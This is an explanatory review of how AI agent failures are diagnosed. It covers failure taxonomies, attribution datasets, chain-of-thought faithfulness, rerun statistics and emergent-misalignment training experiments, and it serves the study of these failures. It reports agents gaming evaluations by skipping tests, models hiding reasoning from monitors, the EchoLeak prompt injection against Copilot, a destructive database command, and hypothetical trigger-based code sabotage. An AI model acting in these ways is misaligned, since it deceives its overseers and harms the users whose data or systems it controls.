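System factors make an agent prone to fail, contextual factors trigger the failure, and cognitive errors are the last step before the harm. Ezell and his co-authors illustrate the four kinds of cognitive error with a coding assistant that adds payments to a website. It might overlook existing code and plan a duplicate (observation), or fail to realise that subscribers need recurring bills (understanding). It might build its own card form when the payment company's ready-made one is safer (decision-making), or leave out error handling (execution). These terms describe flaws in behaviour and do not assume a human-like mind.

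The framework lets an investigator record several causes of one failure and match each to someone who can act on it. It is less useful for separating capability errors from misalignment. It classes both misreading crucial information and manipulating a user into buying a product as cognitive errors, and its detailed list of decision-making errors includes both choosing the wrong goal and forgetting the right one. It also has no category for failures caused by randomness in how the model samples words, although it lists the temperature setting and random seed among the information investigators should obtain to reconstruct a run.

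### What investigators would need for EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a malicious email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could identify a system factor, since the software around the model neither filtered out the email nor blocked the leak, and a contextual factor, the attacker's message in an inbox Copilot could read. They could not identify the cognitive error. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

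The remedy depends on whether the model recognised the attack. If it didn't, the developer would need to train it to spot attacks better or add software that marks untrusted text. If it recognised the attack and complied anyway, the developer would instead have to change how the model responds to attacks it recognises.

To settle the question, investigators would need logs of the email, the intermediate prompts and Copilot's outputs, as well as the model's written reasoning. They would also need documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the repair. More generally, the framework calls for three groups of records:

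- activity logs from the model and every other component
- system documentation, including change logs, the exact model version and its settings
- information about tools, such as their permissions, their errors and their state before and after the agent used them

Within these groups, Ezell and colleagues list 18 kinds of record and mark which causes each could help identify. Only five could help identify cognitive errors: the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, log details such as timestamps, the system's settings, and access to the model itself. A company could therefore hand over every prompt, tool log and training document without showing whether a cognitive error caused the failure.

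The logs may also no longer exist. In 2025, Anthropic deleted most inputs and outputs after 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers arrange for no storage.

### Taxonomies built from transcripts and incident reports

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known taxonomy built from transcripts, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). It was developed for systems in which several agents divide up a task. Six expert annotators studied runs from seven such systems and identified 14 failure modes.

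| Category | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task, disobeying the assigned role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting from the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent, acting against one's own stated reasoning |
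| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking too little, checking wrongly |

"Misalignment" here means poor coordination between agents rather than a bad disposition. Most of the failure modes describe events visible in a transcript. An agent may disobey the task because it misunderstood, because the instruction had dropped out of its context, or because training taught it to take shortcuts. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that similar behaviour can have different root causes. When an agent lacks a fact it needs, another agent may have withheld the fact, the first agent may have ignored it, or the system may have lost it.

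Which failure modes occur also depends on how a system is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found that three of them, including lost history and repeated steps, do not arise when each agent keeps its own private context.

In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) classified 150 production incidents in systems that combine models with search, tools and other software. They took 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies, and sorted all 150 into 23 failure modes by the component boundary where the trouble began. Retrieval, which looks up documents for the model, accounted for 38 incidents. Generation accounted for 31, tools for 29, orchestration (the software that coordinates the parts) for 28 and data exchange between components for 24.

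A transcript that shows only the model's answers can mislead. In one case, a scheduled job rebuilt a company's document index with a new embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching, but nobody updated the software that encoded users' questions. Because the two no longer matched, the search kept returning documents that were mostly irrelevant, and the model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days. Someone who read only those answers might have concluded that the model tended to make things up.

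Paul and Nandy could trace such cases because they accepted only incidents with a documented root cause. This makes their labels more trustworthy than labels inferred from news reports, but it leaves out the incidents nobody could explain. If dispositions acquired in training are harder to diagnose than broken indexes, such dispositions will look rarer than they are.

### Agreement on where a run broke and why

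Agreement between coders was high for both taxonomies, with a kappa of 0.88 for MAST and 0.84 for the compound-system study. Both are well above the alpha of 0.67 that trained safety professionals reached on HFACS categories in Ergai's study, probably partly because coders can see a repeated step or a failed tool call without judging what caused it.

But the coders could also settle their differences before the final measurement. The MAST annotators worked through 15 transcripts in three rounds and revised the definitions between rounds. Paul and Nandy's figure comes after two rounds of reconciliation. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer test because it uses labels from before any discussion. Its annotators read 220 failed runs and reached an alpha of 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step. So agreement is only moderate when coders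 must choose the decisive step rather than describe a visible event.

Judges can agree much less on why a run failed than on what happened in it. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two AI judges labelled 360 runs. They agreed on the round in which the team first shared a piece of information in 87 per cent of cases. They agreed on whether wrong reasoning was to blame in 80 per cent, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.17.

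The annotation guide for *Fine-MFA* (2026), a study of agents that work with images as well as text, shows why such judgements are hard. Annotators had to decide whether an agent misread a value or read it correctly but assigned it to the wrong item, and whether it chose the wrong target or chose the right one but acted on another. The second distinction is close to the difference between a mistake and a slip. Either error can end in the same click, so the annotators looked in the agent's recorded reasoning for evidence of what came before it.

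### Finding the agent and the step

Reading transcripts by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate part of the work. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created the Who&When dataset, which holds 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, a method has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. A step is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, the right answer is the earliest such step:

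t* = min { t : Z(run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0 }

This definition is causal, but three experts judged what would have happened with each correction, and nobody carried the corrections out. The experts spent about 84 hours on the task in total and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels before they discussed them. Accuracy on this dataset therefore measures agreement with expert opinion.

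Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of prompting a language model to name the agent and the step responsible for a failure. The best method for naming the agent was right in 53.5 per cent of cases, and the best for naming the step was right in only 14.2 per cent. Newer methods do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces which earlier steps supplied the information behind the final failure, then asks a language model whether repairing each of up to four candidate errors would have rescued the run, to pick out the one that would. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply prompts current models to find the error, with similar results.

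| Method | Runs in Who&When | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing how errors spread | Shorter | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, plain prompt | Shorter | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Tracing how errors spread | Longer | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain prompt | Longer | 78.6% | 39.3% |

Even the strong methods in the table miss the decisive step in about half of the shorter runs and well over half of the longer ones. The samples are too small to show which method is better. Judging from the percentages they report, Zheng and colleagues tested only about 63 shorter runs and 28 longer ones, so a single longer run changes the score by almost four points.

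Finding the cause of a failure is hard partly because transcripts are incomplete. Who&When records what the agents wrote but not the full inputs each one received. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21 per cent of the cases in Who&When. Their dataset, TraceElephant, includes the inputs and the system's configuration. An AI investigator with this information found the step that caused the failure in 30 per cent of runs, compared with 17 per cent when it had only the outputs. Letting it rerun parts of the task raised the figure to 33 per cent.

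Finding the cause is also difficult because the right answer depends on a convention. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Under the Who&When rule, the invention is the decisive step because it came first and correcting it would have saved the run. Under the TraceElephant rule, the checker is to blame because the run could still have recovered until the check failed. The same transcript could therefore get different labels in the two datasets, even with no dispute about what happened. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues for accepting several answers when a failure is ambiguous.

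Methods do far better when researchers insert the errors themselves, which makes the right answer certain. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program to rank the steps of a run by their wording. The program found 90.9 per cent of inserted errors but only 27.1 per cent of the natural ones in TraceElephant. Inserted errors may stand out more from the surrounding text than natural ones do. The comparison is also uneven because runs with inserted errors averaged about six steps, compared with 27 for the natural failures, and the program had almost 30 times as many runs with inserted errors to learn from.

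Duan and colleagues also tested whether models could name the type of each inserted error. The language model Qwen2.5-14B scored 62 out of 100 for finding the step but only 14 for naming the type. The two scores use different measures, and the model had seen no labelled examples, so the gap overstates how much harder it is to name the type. Still, a developer can find the step without knowing its cause. In the Replit case, people agree that the decisive step was a destructive command but dispute why the agent issued it.

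Automated methods may be more useful for finding patterns across runs than for diagnosing single cases. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified which agent in one system caused the most failures, even though they made many errors on individual runs. Such results can help developers find a weak component, much as HFACS counts can guide training.

### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

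Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning can help distinguish causes that lead to the same actions. If Copilot had written that an email contained a suspicious command and then obeyed the command, investigators could rule out a failure to notice. But reasoning can leave out what influenced the model, and it does not always match what the model does next. In MAST, mismatches between reasoning and action account for 13.2 per cent of failures.

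Researchers at Anthropic measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained a model by rewarding it for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow them almost every time, but in most test settings it mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. These models date from early 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

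A model's internals can also contain information that its answers lack. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models as the models read failed runs. For one model, Qwen 7B, the classifier identified the decisive step in 47.6 per cent of the shorter runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3 per cent. This suggests that a model's text leaves out some of the information inside it, but it does not prove that the model "knew" the answer, because the classifiers learned from labelled examples that the prompted models did not have.

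Reasoning can still be good evidence when it does state a plan. Ezell and colleagues cite work at OpenAI by Baker and colleagues (2025), in which an agent's reasoning set out a strategy for cheating an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. A plan written before the act, and then carried out, is much stronger evidence than a confession written afterwards in answer to a leading question, such as the Replit agent's talk of panic. Plans are also harder to leave out of the reasoning on long tasks. A model can follow a hint on a multiple-choice question without mentioning it, but it may need written reasoning as working memory for a complicated plan. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), a Google DeepMind study, found that models could hide their intentions in tasks that required such reasoning only with substantial help, such as detailed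 strategies written by people.

A model's statement of a misaligned aim can be much stronger evidence for misalignment than silence is against it. Suppose that 5 per cent of failures come from a misaligned aim, and that the model states the aim in a quarter of those cases. Suppose also that similar statements appear in 0.5 per cent of the other failures, perhaps because the model was playing a role. In 10,000 failures, there would be 125 true statements and about 48 misleading ones. A statement would therefore raise the probability of misalignment from 5 to about 72 per cent, while silence would lower it only to 3.8 per cent. The 72 per cent figure depends heavily on how rare misleading statements are. If they appeared in 5 per cent of the other failures, a statement would raise the probability to only 21 per cent.

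Training can make a model's chain of thought less reliable as evidence. Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating instead of stopping. An investigator who reads an innocent-looking chain of thought therefore needs to know whether the developer trained the model this way, which the transcript does not record.

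## Rerunning the same task to separate random from systematic failures

Running the same task again can help separate random failures from systematic ones, because a transcript records only one of the outputs the model might have produced. A decoding accident should usually disappear on a rerun, while a failure caused by a learned disposition should recur. This works well for common failures but badly for rare ones, because a disposition that shows up once in 100 runs looks much like a decoding accident. Recurrence also doesn't prove that a disposition caused the failure. Capability errors, specification gaps and attacks also tend to recur while the model and its input stay the same, and some infrastructure faults can too.

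### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave the idea its fullest test, in research for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. To measure this, they borrowed a formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

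Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. In these terms, error-incoherence is a simple ratio:

error-incoherence = variance / error

A value of 0 means the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and a value near 1 means almost all of its error comes from differences between runs. Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and ran it repeatedly on the same question, whereas statisticians usually estimate variance by retraining a model several times.

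They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks were of four kinds:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge)
- SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs real software and automated tests check the result
- questions about attitudes that matter for safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected
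- a synthetic task, in which small models trained from scratch imitated a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 samples for each question in the first three kinds of task. For GPQA and MMLU, they put ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and ran each set three times. The variance on those questions therefore includes the model's sensitivity to the examples as well as randomness in decoding.

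### A worked example with four options

The main results use a logarithmic version of the formula, but the squared-error version gave similar trends and is easier to follow. Suppose a question has four options and the right answer is A, written as (1, 0, 0, 0). A run that answers A has a squared error of 0, while a run that answers B, written as (0, 1, 0, 0), has a squared error of 1² + 1² = 2.

| Behaviour over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
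|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong answer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A uniformly random choice | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| One harmful answer 1% of the time, otherwise the right one | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |

In the second row, three quarters of the runs are wrong, so the error is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The average answer is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and its squared distance from the right answer is (¾)² + 3 × (¼)² = 0.75. The remaining 0.75 is variance. Even a model that guesses blindly therefore scores only 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5, because its average answer is also wrong.

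The third row matters most for diagnosis. If a model has one right and one wrong outcome and fails with probability p, its error is 2p and its squared bias is 2p², so

error-incoherence = (2p − 2p²) / 2p = 1 − p

The measure is one minus the failure rate. The same formula holds for a single software test in SWE-bench, which the agent's code either passes or fails. A stable disposition that rarely causes failures therefore scores as almost pure noise. If training has left a mail assistant with a slight tendency to obey strangers, and it leaks a file in 1 per cent of runs, it scores 0.99. An assistant that leaks the file equally often because of stray tokens gets the same score.

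The score barely depends on whether the rare failures resemble one another. If the 1 per cent were spread evenly over all three wrong options instead of falling on one harmful answer, the score would rise only from 0.990 to 0.993.

The score also depends on which outcomes researchers count as the same failure. A coding agent might conceal a failing test in every run, but be equally likely to delete the test, rewrite it or invent a report. Its error-incoherence is 0.33 if these count as three different wrong outcomes, but 0 if they all count as concealment.

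### Reasoning length, model size and ensembling

The most robust finding is that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues found this for every model and kind of task when they sorted questions by the length of the models' runs. Questions that produce long runs also tend to be hard, so they also compared longer and shorter runs of the same question, split at its median length. The longer runs were much more incoherent but about as accurate.

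The second comparison controls for the difficulty of the question, but it does not prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A model may reason for longer because a run has already gone wrong. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' values bias their numerical estimates, describes a similar problem. In most of the models it tested, longer reasoning was associated with less bias. But most models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the "bad" side of a threshold, so the association is not evidence that longer reasoning prevents bias.

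Deliberately giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between naturally short and naturally long runs.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. On easy MMLU questions their remaining errors became more consistent, but on the hardest questions bias fell faster than variance, so the errors became less consistent. Hägele and colleagues call this last trend noisy. The errors of Google's Gemma 3 models also became less consistent on the hardest MMLU questions as the models grew, but those of Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

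In the synthetic task, as models grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, their bias again fell much faster than their variance. This is weaker evidence about reruns than it appears, because the models always chose the most probable token. The variance came from starting them at 4,096 different points, not from different outcomes on the same task.

Averaging several answers to the same question, known as ensembling, reduced variance without changing bias, as theory predicts. With 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. For the blind guesser in the table, averaging 32 answers would cut the variance from 0.75 to about 0.02 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.03. The squared bias would still be 0.75, so the averaged answer would be more consistent but no closer to the correct one. Ensembling is also of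 little use to an agent whose actions are irreversible, because it cannot repeat an action such as deleting a database and average the results.

### The dispute over what the measure means

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a February 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, criticizes both the measure and the conclusions. Its main objection is that a share of error doesn't measure how large the error is or how much harm it does. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, for example, would be extremely "incoherent", but the post argues that this is no reason to conclude it won't pursue goals contrary to its users' interests. The post also notes that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly "coherent".

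The worked example supports this complaint. If the second figure is the squared bias, the post's numbers almost exactly match those of a pass-or-fail task that a model fails once in 1,000 runs. A million runs a day would then produce about 1,000 failures. The measure would be the same whether those failures were typing errors or stolen files.

The post also objects that consistent failure can come from a lack of ability rather than bad aims. The smallest models in the synthetic task consistently missed the target because they were too weak to follow the procedure, and nobody would call them misaligned. The same problem affects the multiple-choice results, where a model that always picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has high bias, most likely because of a capability error. High bias therefore doesn't show whether a model lacks ability or has the wrong aim, which is the distinction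 a developer most needs to make.

The post argues that the paper emphasised the exceptions in its results on model size. It notes that for Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell as model size increased in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors and the originator of the "hot mess" theory, replied in the comments. He accepted that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy and revised it. But he maintained that a model with high variance and low bias would be much safer, because any wrong goal it pursued would vary between copies of the model and over time. He thinks an AI that deceives its developers to reach a hidden goal would show up as bias, since it would keep causing the same unwanted outcome. He also expects measured trends to predict the behaviour of far more capable systems better than thought experiments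 do.

His point about deception holds if the AI acts on its goal most of the time, or if researchers rerun the situation that triggers it. Suppose a model sabotages code whenever a file mentions a certain company. It would fail in every rerun with that file, giving an error-incoherence of 0, but researchers who reran the task with other files would see no sabotage. If the model instead sabotages code in 1 per cent of runs with no visible trigger, the formula gives 0.99. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a failure is harmless, although a low score is fair evidence that it is systematic.

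One commenter's objection, that the finding about length is trivial because models naturally make more mistakes on harder tasks, is weaker, since more mistakes do not have to mean more variance. A model that always fails the same 50 of 100 hard tasks and always passes the rest has an error-incoherence of 0. A model that fails each task half the time has the same failure rate but an error-incoherence of 0.5. The finding that errors on long tasks move towards the second pattern therefore adds to what we know about how these models fail.

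The word "incoherence" caused much of the trouble, since it suggests confused reasoning or a lack of stable goals. Another co-author agreed in the comments that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues say more cautiously that the results are "a piece of evidence" that future failures may resemble industrial accidents. They add that coherent pursuit of badly chosen training goals remains a problem.

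### Consistency in newer models and longer tasks

Later studies have examined newer models and agents, though with different formulas. In the broadest, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of 165 general assistant problems and 26 customer-service cases. They score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it succeeds. O'Connor used the same formula for agreement among naval aviators.

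Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This fits the claim that scale alone does not make behaviour uniform. But consistency and error-incoherence are not interchangeable, because Rabanser and colleagues count consistent success as well as consistent failure. An agent that fails 1 per cent of the time scores 0.96 for consistency and 0.99 for error-incoherence, both close to the maximum, because its behaviour is steady and its few errors are exceptions.

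In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet attempted each of 87 tasks five times. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time, so a developer with one saved run of each task could not tell reliable successes from lucky ones.

Comparing success on one attempt with success on several also shows how much failures cluster on particular tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an older result in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61 per cent of single attempts at retail tasks, but succeeded in all eight attempts on only 25 per cent of tasks. If every task had the same 61 per cent chance of success, the second figure would be 0.61⁸, or about 2 per cent. If the model either always passed or always failed each task, the figure would be 61 per cent. The real figure is between these two, so the model passed some tasks reliably and others only by chance.

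*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (Shen and Yao, 2026) seems at first to contradict the finding about scale. Shen and Yao sampled models 20 times per question and looked at questions where the most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers tended to concentrate on one option, more so in larger models and in models trained to reason. On many questions, every wrong answer was the same.

The two results are compatible because Shen and Yao compare wrong answers only with one another, while error-incoherence also counts switching between right and wrong answers. If a model gives the right answer in 40 per cent of runs and the same wrong answer in the other 60 per cent, its errors are perfectly concentrated, but its error-incoherence is 0.4. Shen and Yao's choice of questions also favours concentrated errors, since a wrong answer can win the vote only if enough samples agree on it.

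Whether more reruns help depends on how concentrated the wrong answers are. In the example above, 60 per cent of runs give the same wrong answer, so a majority vote over many runs would almost always return it. If that 60 per cent were spread evenly over three wrong options, each would get 20 per cent, and the right answer would win with 40 per cent. Taking the most common answer therefore protects a user from scattered errors, but not from an error that many runs share.

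There is also direct evidence that unwanted tendencies often appear only some of the time. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) ran five models three times on each prompt and recorded how often they showed an unwanted reaction it calls over-alignment.

| Runs with the reaction, out of 3 | Share of model and prompt pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81.1% |
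| 1 | 8.2% |
| 2 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 6.0% |

About two thirds of the prompt-model pairs that produced over-alignment did so in only one or two of the three runs. The paper calls over-alignment a propensity, meaning that the prompt and the model determine how likely it is, but whether it occurs in a given run is random. Anyone who reran a failed prompt once and got a normal answer could easily have mistaken a real tendency for a glitch.

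### How many reruns a rare failure needs

Small risks add up over reruns just as they do over the steps of a long task. If each run has probability p of failing, the chance of at least one failure in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True failure rate | Seen at least once in 30 runs | In 100 runs | In 300 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
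| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

With 30 samples per question, the usual number in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a failure that occurs in 1 per cent of runs would go unseen about three times in four. Hägele and colleagues checked that 30 samples gave stable averages over a whole set of questions, but note that this may not hold for a single question, where more samples may turn up rare answers. Thirty runs are enough to describe how a model usually fails, but not to rule out a rare and dangerous failure.

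After n runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, provided n is fairly large. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. Five runs are too few for this approximation, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 45 per cent, so a user who reruns a failed request a few times and sees no further trouble has learned very little about how often it fails.

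With few reruns, it is also hard to tell an accident from a tendency. Under the eight-repeat rule that Wang and colleagues used to identify rare slips, a harmful choice with a true probability of one in five would count as a slip about 48 per cent of the time. Because the rule classified harmful choices as slips so readily, their finding that few were rare slips is more convincing.

Hundreds of reruns are practical for a short question but take a lot of time and compute for an agent that works for hours. Researchers have tried several ways around this. For example, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each of many test queries is to produce a given behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so the method can forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested.

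Researchers can also make the behaviour more common. *Propensity Inference* (2026) typically found no unsanctioned behaviour in its first evaluations, so it changed the test environment until some appeared. It warns that this can be circular. If researchers adjust a scenario until the model misbehaves, the failure rate reflects their search as well as the model. To limit the problem, the paper tested each change on randomly chosen versions of the scenario instead of the version most likely to provoke misbehaviour.

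A third approach trains a separate sampler to produce realistic examples of the rare behaviour. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for such samplers, found that no training method from earlier work beat a simple baseline. The baseline samples the original model until the behaviour appears and then trains on those examples, so finding the first examples still takes slow, repeated sampling.

### Why reruns differ with random choice switched off

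Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the same request can still produce different text, so a failure at this setting doesn't necessarily come from the model itself. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to how busy the server is.

A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so it rounds its results, and the order of additions can change a sum. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is rounded away, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding the 0.1. A model's scores come from enormous numbers of additions, so a different order can shift them slightly.

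The order of the additions depends on other people's requests. A server processes requests in batches, and its routines split up the additions differently for large and small batches. When more people use the service, the batch grows, which changes the rounding and shifts the tokens' scores slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word.

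Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company replaced the model's routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. A separate test with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some improvement.

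A rerun at temperature zero is an exact repetition only if the server uses routines whose results don't depend on the rest of the batch, or if the whole batch is the same. Some variation between runs therefore has nothing to do with random sampling. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so the inconsistency they found in those models came from sources such as rounding and server load.

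### Failures that recur for other reasons

Server load can also make an infrastructure fault look like a disposition of the model. Suppose a faulty routine runs only when batches are large. A developer who repeats a failed request during busy hours will see it fail again and may blame the model's training, while one who repeats it at night will see it succeed and may call the first failure bad luck. Some real faults have been similarly confusing.

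Ordinary software bugs recur whenever the conditions that trigger them recur, so a repeated failure can still be a bug. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that certain agent failures recurred with the same prompts, models and system design, and wrongly argues that this rules out implementation bugs. Running the same weights on different serving software would be a better test of whether the implementation is at fault.

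A failure that recurs across reruns is as compatible with limited capability as with misalignment. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) ran agents three times on each task and compared how closely they followed the usual successful path. Behaviour varied most on tasks with mixed results and less on tasks that the agents always failed. The paper interprets consistent failure as a sign of limited capability, whereas *The Hot Mess of AI* treats consistent error as corresponding to misalignment. Both readings fit the same results, and more reruns would not decide between them.

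Even a genuine tendency may be narrower than repeated runs suggest. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) asked models questions with many valid answers, 30 times each, and counted a prompt as biased if at least 20 responses gave the same answer. It then reframed the questions, and called a bias deep if the favourite answer survived and shallow if it did not. An agent that fails in all 30 reruns of one prompt may likewise have a broad disposition or only a habit tied to that wording, and rerunning the same prompt cannot distinguish the two.

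## Experiments that change a model's training

A failure that recurs on every rerun may come from a lack of ability, a server bug or a bad disposition. To help tell such causes apart, researchers can train a known flaw into a model, then look for signs that distinguish it from other models. They call the flawed model a model organism. A good experiment also has a control, a copy of the same starting model that receives similar training without the flaw, because a sign that appears in both copies can't identify the flaw.

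These results suggest that a few conversations are unlikely to be enough to diagnose a model. Training can accidentally create broad misaligned dispositions, which often appear in only a minority of runs. Auditors often fail to find a flaw when they don't already know what it is.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a narrow task. They used about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists, among other examples, suggestions of violence as a way to make quick cash.

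*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests.

The teaching control is the more informative one because that model learned to write exactly the same flawed code, and only the apparent reason for writing it differed. Betley and colleagues suggested that a teacher's request gives the assistant a harmless reason to write the flaw, whereas a hidden flaw in an ordinary answer suggests that the assistant means harm. If so, the model learned both a way of writing code and something about the kind of assistant it was imitating.

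The original study found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight questions, but it had picked those questions afterwards for their interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent, according to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three other models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, also gave misaligned answers in a minority of samples (27 to 35 per cent, from 168 prompts with eight runs each).

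These models are real examples of a disposition that appears in only some runs and could be mistaken for noise. The controls show that training caused the disposition.

### Follow-up studies of emergent misalignment

The effect is real but far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models twice each with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters (weights), became significantly misaligned both times, and three more did so once. The same data can produce a disposition in one training run and not in the next, so finding bad examples in a model's training data does not prove it has the disposition.

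Misalignment also tended to appear late, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the coding skill. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable product of overtraining.

Some answers that look misaligned may come from a model that fine-tuning has damaged. To tell damage from misalignment, Domingues and colleagues measure coherence, capability and refusals alongside eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. They also compare most of their misaligned models with controls trained on the same prompts but with good answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment. Models that misbehaved at nearly the same overall rate did so in quite different ways. But Domingues and colleagues trained each model only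 once per dataset, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that another random seed could change the findings.

Small features of the training data can also affect the results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples could cure a misaligned model almost at once, then traced most of the effect to a difference in the length of the answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) converted training data between advice and code while keeping the content the same. Training on advice produced more misalignment than training on the same content as code.

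Li and colleagues also found a way to predict where misalignment will appear. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity on each test prompt and measured its distance from the average activity on the training prompts. The closer a test prompt was, the more harmful the answers tended to be after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. The disposition therefore looks more like a habit that weakens with distance from the training prompts than a complete change of character.

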